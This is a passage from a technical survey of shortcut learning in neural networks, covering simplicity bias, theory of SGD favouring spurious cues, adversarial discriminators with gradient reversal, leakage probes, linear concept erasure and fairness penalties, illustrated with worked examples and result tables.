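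Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cue contributes more to the output than the signal does if there are few enough examples where the two conflict, the cue's amplitude is large enough and there are enough noise features. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. This effect would explain why networks trained on Waterbirds classified the worst group almost perfectly in training but poorly in testing.

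A linear classifier with many irrelevant inputs can learn a shortcut, which seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no bias towards available features. But their inputs varied in only two directions, so a classifier had no noise it could use to memorise training examples, and their theory uses the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. They find a bias towards available features only in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their analysis, a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and distance between the class averages.

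### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability depends on its simplicity as well as its amplitude. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature alone allows. If all positive values belong to one class and all negative values to the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

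Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Separating the classes took a decision boundary with one linear piece using the simplest feature, and four pieces using any of the other 49. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which destroyed its relation to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

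Four standard image networks classified pictures that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. All four used only the digit, even though one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Networks of several sizes scored 94% to 95% on test data, but their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. The networks' training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples on which the simple feature failed, much like the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues.

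Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, and report that neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training made networks use the complex features. Their definition of simplicity depends on datasets built to fit it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined it rigorously for these one-hidden-layer networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). In photographs and text, where nobody can count the pieces, the claim that cues are simpler than signals remains a hypothesis.

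Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a preference for large margins, whereas Shah and colleagues argue that networks end up with small margins because they ignore features that would enlarge them. Both can be right because the data differ. A cue of amplitude 10 gives a large margin with only a small weight. In the datasets of Shah and colleagues, the features have similar amplitudes, and a classifier that combined them all would have the largest margin. Pezeshki and colleagues add that a network can have a large margin in its hidden layers but a small one in its inputs. Increasing the margin therefore does not reliably prevent shortcuts.

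### A proof for XOR beside a linear cue

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a two-layer ReLU network learns a shortcut, without treating the network as linear. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two: +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are random. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of examples.

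Training passes through three stages:

- In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the unit pushes the prediction towards the cue.
- The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the signal grow too, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √d.
- For the rest of training, the margins on agreeing examples are large. The factor σ(−yf) is therefore small for nearly all the data, and the signal's weights almost stop growing.

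The theorem applies when conflicting examples are extremely rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even after the network has trained for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the cue.

If λ, the fraction of examples that conflict with the cue, stays fixed, the network may eventually learn the signal. The cue alone can raise the average margin only to log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 when 10% of examples conflict. Above that level, the conflicting examples push the cue's weights back down, which gives the signal a chance to grow. In simulations with enough conflicting examples, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but a simplified calculation for one unit gives the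 signal a growth rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so learning the signal would take more than four times as long at 1%.

### Which layers encode the cue

A remedy that changes only part of a network has to change the part that produces the shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part contributes. They took four kinds of image network pretrained on ImageNet, divided each into six blocks and fine-tuned them on two versions of each dataset. In the clean version the cue was uninformative, and in the skewed version it nearly always matched the label. They tested every network on clean images. Training on skewed rather than clean data raised ResNet-18's error on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 18.2%.

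They then trained hybrid networks to find where a network encodes the cue and where it loses the signal. For the cue, they trained the early blocks on clean data and the later blocks on skewed data, and measured how far the error fell below that of a network trained only on skewed data. For the signal, they took the early blocks from a network trained on skewed data, trained the later blocks on clean data, and measured how much extra error remained. Moving the dividing line one block at a time let them assign a share of the effect to each block.

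Where a network encoded the cue depended on the cue and the architecture. For a digit printed in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, about 80% of the encoding occurred in the second and third blocks of a small vision transformer, while 72% occurred in the fourth block of VGG-11, a convolutional network. For gender in CelebA, about 60% or more occurred in the fifth block of all four networks. The loss of the intended signal was more consistent across networks and datasets, with 67% to 88% of it always occurring in the last block, a single linear layer.

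Tsoy and Konstantinov call this loss "forgetting", but training the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, so most of the information about the signal was still in the representation and the final layer was not using it. This is compatible with the experiments of Shah and colleagues, which showed that complex features did not affect a network's output but did not show that the hidden layers lacked them. Pretraining probably helped as well, since these networks had learned to recognise objects before they were trained on data containing the cue. The result favours methods that retrain only the final layer, but the remaining 12% to 33% of the extra error shows that the earlier layers also matter.

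### Batch size and input noise

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that gradient descent on the full training set settles on the cue, while the randomness of small batches in SGD moves training towards the signal. They model each training example as a player whose gradient strengthens either a part of the network that detects the cue or a part that detects the signal. The player's payoff is the fall in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. The game has two equilibria, one in which all examples strengthen the cue's part and one in which they all strengthen the signal's. In experiments on ColorMNIST, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. Adding random noise to the images increased it, so some of the regularisers described later may do the same.

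LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD can favour the cue, whereas the game-theoretic analysis by Li and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. Two differences in their assumptions may explain this. LaBonte and Muthukumar require large batches, which make SGD behave more like full gradient descent. Li and colleagues assume that separate parts for the cue and the signal already exist, but in the XOR simulations such parts formed only when conflicting examples were common enough. The game-theoretic result is therefore weak evidence that small batches would help when conflicting examples are very rare.

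### When the data cannot identify the signal

In the logistic example, only the conflicting examples lower the cue's weight. If the cue is always right in training, its gradient is three times the signal's at every step, and its contribution to the output stays nine times as large throughout training. The resulting classifier gets every example wrong on a test set with the cue reversed.

No amount of extra data of the same kind would help a classifier choose the signal over the cue, because both rules fit every training example equally well, as in the stars-and-moons example. Nothing in the training set shows which rule is the intended one, so a method that chooses the signal must use information from outside the data.

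Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. The network can learn chess or learn to follow arrows, and either gives zero loss on the book's games. They argue that the real fault is that the network stops learning once it has found the arrows, even though the book also contains the information needed to play chess. Learning both would be an improvement, but the network would still have to rely on what it has learned about chess, rather than on the arrow, when an arrow marks a bad move.

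A few training examples in which the cue and the intended signal conflict provide some evidence for the signal, but a network can memorise them. Regularisers therefore rely on assumptions about how cues differ from signals. The methods in the following sections use five main assumptions.

| Assumption about the cue | What a regulariser can do with it | Where it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has labelled it in the training data | Remove the labelled information from the representation | The hospital that supplied a scan |
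| It is visible in one part of the input | Train against a model that sees only that part | Hypotheses in SNLI |
| It is local | Discourage predictions that small patches can support | Texture in photographs |
| It is simple | Restrain the features that a network learns most easily | Colour in ColorMNIST |
| It is the feature best correlated with the label | Disturb or penalise the most predictive directions | Colour that matches 90% of labels |

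Any of these assumptions can be wrong for a particular dataset. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" are local, simple and strongly correlated with the label, but they are part of the intended signal. When colour matches the label for only 70% of ColorMNIST images, shape is the better-correlated feature, so a regulariser that assumes the better-correlated feature is the cue would suppress shape.

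## Adversarial discriminators that hide a labelled cue

If the training data includes labels for the cue, a regulariser can use them to remove the cue from the representation. A classifier can't rely on which hospital a scan came from if the scan's representation, its only input, contains no information about the hospital. The usual tool is an *adversarial discriminator*, a second classifier that learns to predict the cue from the representation. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator fail, while also learning the main task together with the final classifier.

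Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced a simple way to train such a system. They had labelled images from one source and wanted to classify unlabelled images from another. Their cue was each image's source, or domain, so networks of this kind became known as domain-adversarial networks. The method works the same way for any labelled cue.

### The objective and one training step

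Let θf, θy and θd be the weights of the encoder, the final classifier and the discriminator. L_y is the loss on the label, and L_d is the discriminator's loss on the cue. The objective is

E(θf, θy, θd) = L_y(θf, θy) − λ·L_d(θf, θd)

Training adjusts the weights θf and θy to minimise E and the weights θd to maximise it. Because of the minus sign, maximising E over θd makes the discriminator as accurate as possible. The constant λ sets how much hiding the cue matters relative to the main task.

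Ordinary gradient descent lowers a single quantity, but here the encoder has to raise L_d while the discriminator lowers it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the two. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Standard software can then update all three parts at once, with step size μ:

- θf ← θf − μ(∂L_y/∂θf − λ·∂L_d/∂θf)
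- θy ← θy − μ·∂L_y/∂θy
- θd ← θd − μ·∂L_d/∂θd

A small example shows what the reversal does to the encoder. Let the label, the signal s and the cue c each be +1 or −1. The signal always equals the label, and the cue agrees with it in 80% of examples. The encoder outputs one number, h = w_s·s + w_c·c, and both weights start at 0.5. The final classifier outputs h, the discriminator outputs 2h, and both use the logistic loss from earlier. Let λ = 1 and μ = 0.1.

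When the cue agrees with a positive label, h = 1. The label loss has a gradient of −0.269 with respect to h, and the discriminator's loss has a gradient of −0.238, which the layer reverses to +0.238. The two nearly cancel, leaving −0.031. When the cue conflicts with a positive label, h = 0. The label gradient is −0.5 and the reversed gradient is −1, so they add up to −1.5. Negative labels give gradients of the same size with opposite signs.

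Averaged over all examples, the gradient is −0.324 for w_s and +0.276 for w_c. The step raises w_s to 0.532 and lowers w_c to 0.472. Without the discriminator, w_s would also have risen to 0.532, but w_c would have risen to 0.512. Agreeing and conflicting examples each account for about half of the difference in w_c, although only a fifth of the examples conflict.

The discriminator's gradients are mostly noise early in training, so Ganin and Lempitsky increased its weight, λ, gradually from 0, at which it sends no gradient back to the encoder. They used λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

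The table gives their results. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs. The last column shows the results for a network trained on labelled images from the new source.

| Labelled source → new source | Ordinary training | With discriminator | Trained on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Computer-generated numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
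| SVHN → MNIST | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Computer-generated road signs → photographed signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

The method failed to adapt a network from MNIST to SVHN, whose house numbers vary much more. Even its successes came under favourable conditions. The networks trained on unlabelled images from the new source, which a designer preparing for an unknown hospital does not have. MNIST-M also contains the same digits as MNIST, so an image's source does not help predict its digit. A shortcut cue does predict the label, which makes it much harder to remove.

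### What the encoder minimises when the discriminator is optimal

Suppose the discriminator reaches the lowest possible loss for the current encoder. Its output is then the true probability of each cue value given the representation. Its loss is the conditional entropy H(C|H), the uncertainty about the cue C that remains when the representation H is known. The encoder therefore minimises

L_y − λ·H(C|H) = L_y + λ·I(C;H) − λ·H(C)

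where I(C;H) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the cue. H(C) depends only on the data, so the encoder is minimising the label loss plus λ times the information about the cue. When that information reaches zero, the representations have the same distribution for every cue value. The discriminator for a balanced two-valued cue can then only guess, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

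A real discriminator falls short of the optimum. Its loss is higher than H(C|H), so the penalty underestimates how much information remains.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, connected the method to an older bound on the error at a new source:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + β + terms that shrink with more data

The divergence is twice the largest difference between the two sources in how often a classifier from a given family outputs 1. A discriminator with error ε gives the estimate 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the discriminator is at chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The last important term, β, is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can have on the two sources. The encoder can reduce the source error and the divergence, but it can't keep β small because measuring β requires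 labels from the new source. The bound also requires a discriminator at least as flexible as the final classifier.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which hiding the source makes β as bad as it can be. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 0 from the old source and between 1 and 2 from the new one. The correct label is 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, so a single rule classifies everything correctly. An encoder can add 1 to the old inputs and subtract 1 from the new ones. Both sources then fill the range from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the inputs labelled 1 now lie in the upper half for the old source and the lower half for the new one, so any classifier of the encoded inputs that is always right on the old source is always wrong on the new one.

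Gradient reversal has another weakness. A discriminator that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right, since anyone can invert its answers, yet the reversed loss keeps pushing the encoder past the point of guessing. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, used a *confusion loss* instead:

−(1/K)·Σₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of cue values and pₖ is the probability the discriminator gives to value k. The confusion loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With two values, it is 0.693 when each gets 50% and 1.204 when one gets 10% and the other 90%. Training alternates between improving the discriminator until its loss stops falling and updating the encoder with the label loss plus 0.1 times the confusion loss.

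Alvi and colleagues tested this on photographs of actors. In one experiment, the training images showed only women aged up to 30 and men aged 40 or over. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women at every age, unlearning age raised the accuracy of a gender classifier from 70% to 86%. With the ages swapped, accuracy rose from 62% to 82%. The benefit was smaller when the cue was weaker. In the full collection, women were younger only on average. Unlearning gender there lowered an age classifier's score from 78.9% to 78.1%, although it made the classifier's predictions for men and women more alike.

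### The accuracy ceiling

Forcing predictions to be independent of a cue limits accuracy when the cue predicts the label. Suppose 1,000 examples are split equally between positive and negative labels, and a cue is present in half of them and agrees with the label 80% of the time. Of the 500 examples with the cue, 400 are positive. Of the 500 without it, 100 are positive. Independence means that the classifier must label the same number positive in each group. If that number is 250, it misses at least 150 positives in the first group and wrongly labels at least 150 negatives as positive in the second, for at least 300 errors in total. No other number gives fewer errors, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

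In general, let r be the fraction of examples that the classifier calls positive and q the share in which the cue agrees with the label. Its error is at least |r − q| in the group with the cue and |r − (1 − q)| in the group without it. These add up to at least 2q − 1 for any r, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − (2q − 1)/2 = 3/2 − q

The ceiling is 70% when q is 0.8, 60% when it is 0.9 and 50% when the cue is always right.

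A classifier that used only the intended signal could be 100% accurate on these data, but its predictions would agree with the cue 80% of the time because the labels do. Requiring predictions to be completely independent of the cue therefore rules out perfect accuracy and limits it to 70%. One classifier that reaches this limit gets every conflicting example right but only 62.5% of the agreeing ones, so for a given label its predictions still depend on the cue, but in reverse.

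Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the corresponding lower bound on error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If predictions are independent of the group, the errors in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their shares of positive labels. In the example that difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, an average error of 30%. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a version that covers imperfect hiding:

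error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½·(d(labels) − d(representations))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ between the groups at least as much as the representations do. With a perfectly hidden cue and 80% agreement, it gives an average error of at least 7%, which is much weaker than 30%. However, it shows that making the representations more alike can increase the unavoidable error.

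The limit is severe for the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, where the pneumonia rate was 34% at one hospital system and 1% at the other. If predictions were independent of the hospital system, the error rates at the two systems would add up to at least 33 percentage points. A program that never diagnosed pneumonia would total 35 points, so predictions that completely hid the hospital system could do little better.

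Adversarial training can avoid this limit on accuracy by conditioning the discriminator on the label. The discriminator receives the correct label as an extra input, or a separate discriminator handles each label. With an optimal discriminator, the encoder is trained to minimise I(C;H|Y), the information that the representation H carries about the cue C beyond what the label Y already reveals. Among patients with pneumonia, for example, the representation should not reveal the hospital. A perfectly accurate classifier can meet this requirement because its predictions reveal nothing about the cue beyond what the label does.

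Balancing the data also works. If cue and label agree in 80% of examples, giving each conflicting example four times the weight of an agreeing one makes the cue independent of the label. The effective q becomes 0.5 and the ceiling rises to 100%. But a network can memorise the few conflicting examples, which carry the heavier weights.

Neither remedy helps when the cue always matches the label in training. Balancing needs examples where the two conflict, and there are none. Conditioning on the label imposes no constraint, because the label already reveals the cue. Removing the cue without conditioning would also remove the information needed to predict the label. In the experiment with young women and older men, hiding age completely on the training images would have hidden gender as well, so the improvement must have come from partial removal, or from training the age discriminator on other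 photographs, which the method of Alvi and colleagues allows.

### Information that a fresh attacker can recover

The discriminator's accuracy is a poor measure of how much information about the cue remains. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* by training a new probe, which they called an attacker, on the trained encoder's representations. *Leakage* is the cue information that the attacker can recover.

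Each set of experiments used about 160,000 tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a happy or a sad emoji, and another was whether it had mentioned another user. The cues were the author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age, each reduced to two values. Balancing the data made cue and label independent, which removed the accuracy ceiling and meant that guessing would score 50%. The encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads the words in order.

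| Task and cue | Task accuracy, without → with discriminator | Attacker's accuracy, without → with discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

The encoders had learned about race, gender and age, although none of these attributes helped with the task. Adversarial training removed 59% of the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting race in the sentiment task, but only 16% of its advantage in predicting gender.

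In the sentiment task, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, suggesting that the encoder had hidden the cue. However, an attacker with the same architecture, using the same tweets, reached 56.0%. One difference is that the encoder kept changing while the discriminator trained, but was fixed when the attacker trained. The attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

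Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not fully hidden the cue even in the tweets it trained on. Attackers limited to those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and cue. Rare words explain part of the leakage. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than those on which the attackers disagreed, perhaps because the encoder saw those words too few times to adjust how it treated them. Most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the network, with less from its word vectors.

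They then tried to strengthen the discriminator. The table shows how accurately the attacker predicts race in the sentiment task, and gender and age in the mention task.

| Discriminator | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger (best of five sizes) | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Heavier (best λ from 1.5 to 5) | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
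| Five at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

None of these changes brought the attacker's accuracy close to 50% on every cue, and no setting was best for all three. With 5,000 hidden units in the discriminator, the attacker recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no discriminator. Raising λ to 5 reduced the sentiment classifier to chance accuracy. With ten discriminators, the main task did not train, and combining the changes brought no further improvement.

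Results were worse on skewed data, where each sentiment came mostly from one group, in proportions such as 80 to 20. With one discriminator, the attacker's accuracy on race fell from 73.5% to 60.6%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 76.8%. With five discriminators, the attacker's accuracy fell to 58.6%. Predictions independent of race could not exceed 70% accuracy on data with those proportions, so the network probably still used race to predict sentiment.

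### Why a failed probe does not prove removal

An attacker gives only a lower bound on leakage, since a different attacker might recover more. A further problem is that a classifier trained to predict the cue will also use the intended signal when the two are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this is likely even if the representation contains features of the cue that predict it perfectly on their own.

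A removal method that relies on such a classifier can therefore weaken the intended signal and leave part of the cue in place, while the classifier's falling accuracy makes the removal look successful. Kumar and colleagues found such failures in synthetic data, MultiNLI and tweets. In the worst case, removal can destroy every feature that the main task needs.

Linear erasure gives up the contest between two networks in return for a narrower but clearer guarantee. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from a finished representation h, takes that classifier's weight vector w, and removes the part of h that lies along w:

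h ← h − (w·h / |w|²)·w

It then trains another linear classifier on the result and repeats the process until such classifiers fail to predict the cue. Each round can also remove some of the intended signal.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repetition with a formula in *LEACE*. They proved that linear classifiers cannot use a representation to lower their loss on the cue if and only if the average representation is the same for every cue value. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible in mean squared distance. For a cue with two values, it removes a single direction.

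The earlier example shows what this guarantee covers. Suppose the representation contains the signal s and the cue c separately, and they agree in 80% of examples. LEACE deletes c and replaces s with s − 0.6c. When c is +1, the new value is 0.4 in agreeing examples and −1.6 in conflicting ones, which average to zero when weighted by frequency. When c is −1, the values are −0.4 and 1.6, which also average to zero. The sign still always gives the label, so performance on the main task is unaffected. But each of the four values occurs with only one cue value, so a nonlinear attacker can recover the cue perfectly. Linear erasure therefore suits a representation that will be used only by a linear final layer. Even there, the guarantee applies to the loss and not the accuracy, since guessing the cue from the sign would be right 80% of the time.

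*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared INLP with adversarial training on tweets by two dialect groups. Dialect and sentiment agreed in 80% of the training tweets, and the test data were balanced. The model had two trainable layers on top of a fixed pretrained network. One adversarial method used several discriminators, with a penalty that pushed their internal representations apart so that they would not all learn the same thing. The recognition gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of happy tweets that the classifier recognised. The last two columns show how accurately a linear attacker predicted dialect.

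| Method | Accuracy | Recognition gap | Dialect from representation | Dialect from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Diverse discriminators | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The discriminators hardly reduced leakage from the representation, but they raised accuracy and greatly reduced the recognition gap. INLP removed far more of the linearly readable information but helped much less. A designer who wants to suppress a shortcut should therefore measure accuracy on conflicting examples as well as leakage. Leakage matters more when the aim is privacy, and Han and colleagues conclude that none of these methods protects privacy.

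Later results for linear erasure were also mixed. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) applied INLP and RLACE, which uses a linear version of the adversarial game, to the pretrained language models BERT and the newer DeBERTa. On tweets, INLP reduced the gap between dialect groups by about a quarter with BERT, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.6%. With DeBERTa, average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 63.3%, with a standard deviation of 16 points over five runs. When the models predicted people's occupations from short biographies, neither method changed the gap between men and women much.

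### Penalties that need no discriminator

Training a second network is only one way to measure how much a representation or prediction depends on a cue. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares representations directly. With a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar pairs, its square is

E[k(h₀, h₀′)] + E[k(h₁, h₁′)] − 2·E[k(h₀, h₁)]

Here h₀ and h₀′ are representations of two examples with one cue value, and h₁ and h₁′ are representations of two with the other. The result is large when examples resemble others with the same cue value more than they resemble those with the other value. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) similarly tests whether examples with similar predictions tend to share a cue value. Gradient descent can minimise both as ordinary penalties, although the computation required grows with the square of the batch size. An even simpler penalty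 is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared adversarial training with direct penalties on the Adult census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income and the cue is gender. The parity gap is the difference in how often the classifier predicts a high income for men and for women. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually have a high income. Liu and colleagues' own penalty compares the two groups' whole distributions of predictions.

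| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on average predictions | 82.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Penalty on whole distributions | 83.0% | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by four points and left the average parity gap almost unchanged, but results varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to the difficulty of optimising an adversarial objective. The comparison favours the two penalties over the discriminator, because Liu and colleagues were promoting one of them and the other, the penalty on average predictions, directly targets the parity gap. That penalty more than doubled the opportunity gap, which fits the calculation behind the accuracy ceiling, in which equal prediction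 rates require treating people with the same label differently.

A much larger comparison, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It covered 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of census records, credit decisions, faces and similar material. HSIC gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness. Changing the weight of the penalty controlled that balance for most methods, but not for adversarial training, even with gradient reversal to stabilise it. Orgad and Belinkov abandoned adversarial training early in their work because they found it "highly unstable and impractical".

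These comparisons measured fairness on data like the training set and did not test what happens when the cue reverses, so they are better evidence about how hard it is to train a discriminator than about out-of-distribution accuracy. Kernel penalties also need labels for the cue, and the accuracy ceiling applies to them whenever they force predictions to be independent of the cue.

### Uses in medical imaging

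Medical images often come with labelled cues because hospitals record the scanner, the site and the patient's age and sex. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to hide the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. The direction is a sign of illness because technicians often use a different one for patients who are too ill to stand. Hiding it improved the classifier's performance at a hospital that had supplied no training images.

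Other researchers have accounted for the correlation between cue and diagnosis. In *Training Confounder-Free Deep Learning Models for Medical Applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) trained networks on tasks such as recognising HIV infection from brain scans, where patients' ages could serve as a cue. They trained the age-predicting network only on people without HIV. This form of conditioning on the label avoids penalising brain changes that both age and HIV can cause.

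In *Deep Learning-Based Unlearning of Dataset Bias for MRI Harmonisation and Confound Removal*, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021) adapted the confusion loss to hide the scanner's identity from a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. If one scanner has examined mostly young people and another mostly old people, hiding the scanner's identity can also remove information about age, so they applied the confusion loss only to people in the age range common to the scanners.

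Adversarial methods have worked less well on images of skin lesions. Bissoto and colleagues used one to remove artefacts they had labelled, such as rulers and ink marks, and concluded that such methods were not yet ready to solve the problem. A discriminator trained on labels for rulers does not train the encoder to discard an unlabelled cue, such as a difference between cameras.

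## Adversaries that see only part of the input

A discriminator that hides a labelled cue is no use against cues that nobody has labelled or even noticed. SNLI has many such cues. For example, Gururangan and colleagues found that crowd workers often wrote a "possibly true" hypothesis by adding a purpose. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker wrote that she was selling them to provide for her family. A designer who cannot list all these cues may still know that they are in the hypothesis, which should not reveal the label without the premise.

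In natural language inference, the designer can train an adversary to predict the task label from the hypothesis's representation alone. Training adjusts the hypothesis encoder so that the adversary fails but the main classifier, which also receives the premise, succeeds. In visual question answering, the adversary receives only the question, and in image recognition, only a small patch of the picture. This design needs only the task labels, but it assumes that the adversary's part of the input should not be enough to give the answer.

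The objective has the same form as before:

L_y(P, H) − λ·L_a(H)

L_y is the main classifier's loss on premise P and hypothesis H, L_a is the adversary's loss on the hypothesis alone, and λ sets the adversary's weight. Training again uses a gradient reversal layer, but it now trains the encoder to remove information about the label itself.

### A derivation and a toy example

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derived this objective from a harder task, in which a model predicts the premise from the hypothesis and the label y. A cue in the hypothesis does not help with that task, because the model already has the label. By Bayes' rule,

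log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

Belinkov and colleagues treat the middle term as a constant. This leaves the main classifier's log-probability for the right label, minus the label's log-probability given the hypothesis alone, which the adversary estimates.

One test of the method used a toy dataset in which each premise and hypothesis is the letter a or b, and the label is "true" when the letters match. Neither letter predicts the label alone, so this is the XOR problem again. In the training set, the letter c was added to every hypothesis with the label "true". After ordinary training, the network relied only on c and scored 50% on test examples without it. Adding a weak adversary made no difference. With a strong enough adversary, the network scored 100% on the test and still classified every training example correctly.

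The toy dataset suits the method because the encoder can discard c and keep a and b. In real data, the cue is often part of the content the classifier needs. For example, the same group counted that 88% of the hypotheses containing the word "sleeping" were contradictions, which makes the word a cue. But a classifier also needs the word to detect that a hypothesis in which the dog is sleeping contradicts a premise in which it is running. If the encoder removes the word to keep it from the adversary, the main classifier loses it too.

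### Hypothesis-only adversaries on SNLI

The group tested the method on SNLI in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019). They used InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis with separate recurrent networks, and attached the adversary to the hypothesis encoder.

They also tried *premise swapping*, which needs no second classifier. In a fraction of the training examples, they replaced the premise with one from another example, kept the old label, and reversed the gradient that reached the hypothesis encoder. This penalises the model for giving the old label without the premise that justified it. The method assumes that the old label is now wrong, but a hypothesis that was "possibly true" of one photograph may well be possibly true of another. The derivation also gives only weak support. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over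 swapped premises is at least as large as the quantity that training is meant to raise, so the loss can rise even if that quantity doesn't.

| Method | SNLI test | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| Hypothesis-only adversary | 83.6% | 66.3% |
| Premise swapping | 78.3% | 55.6% |

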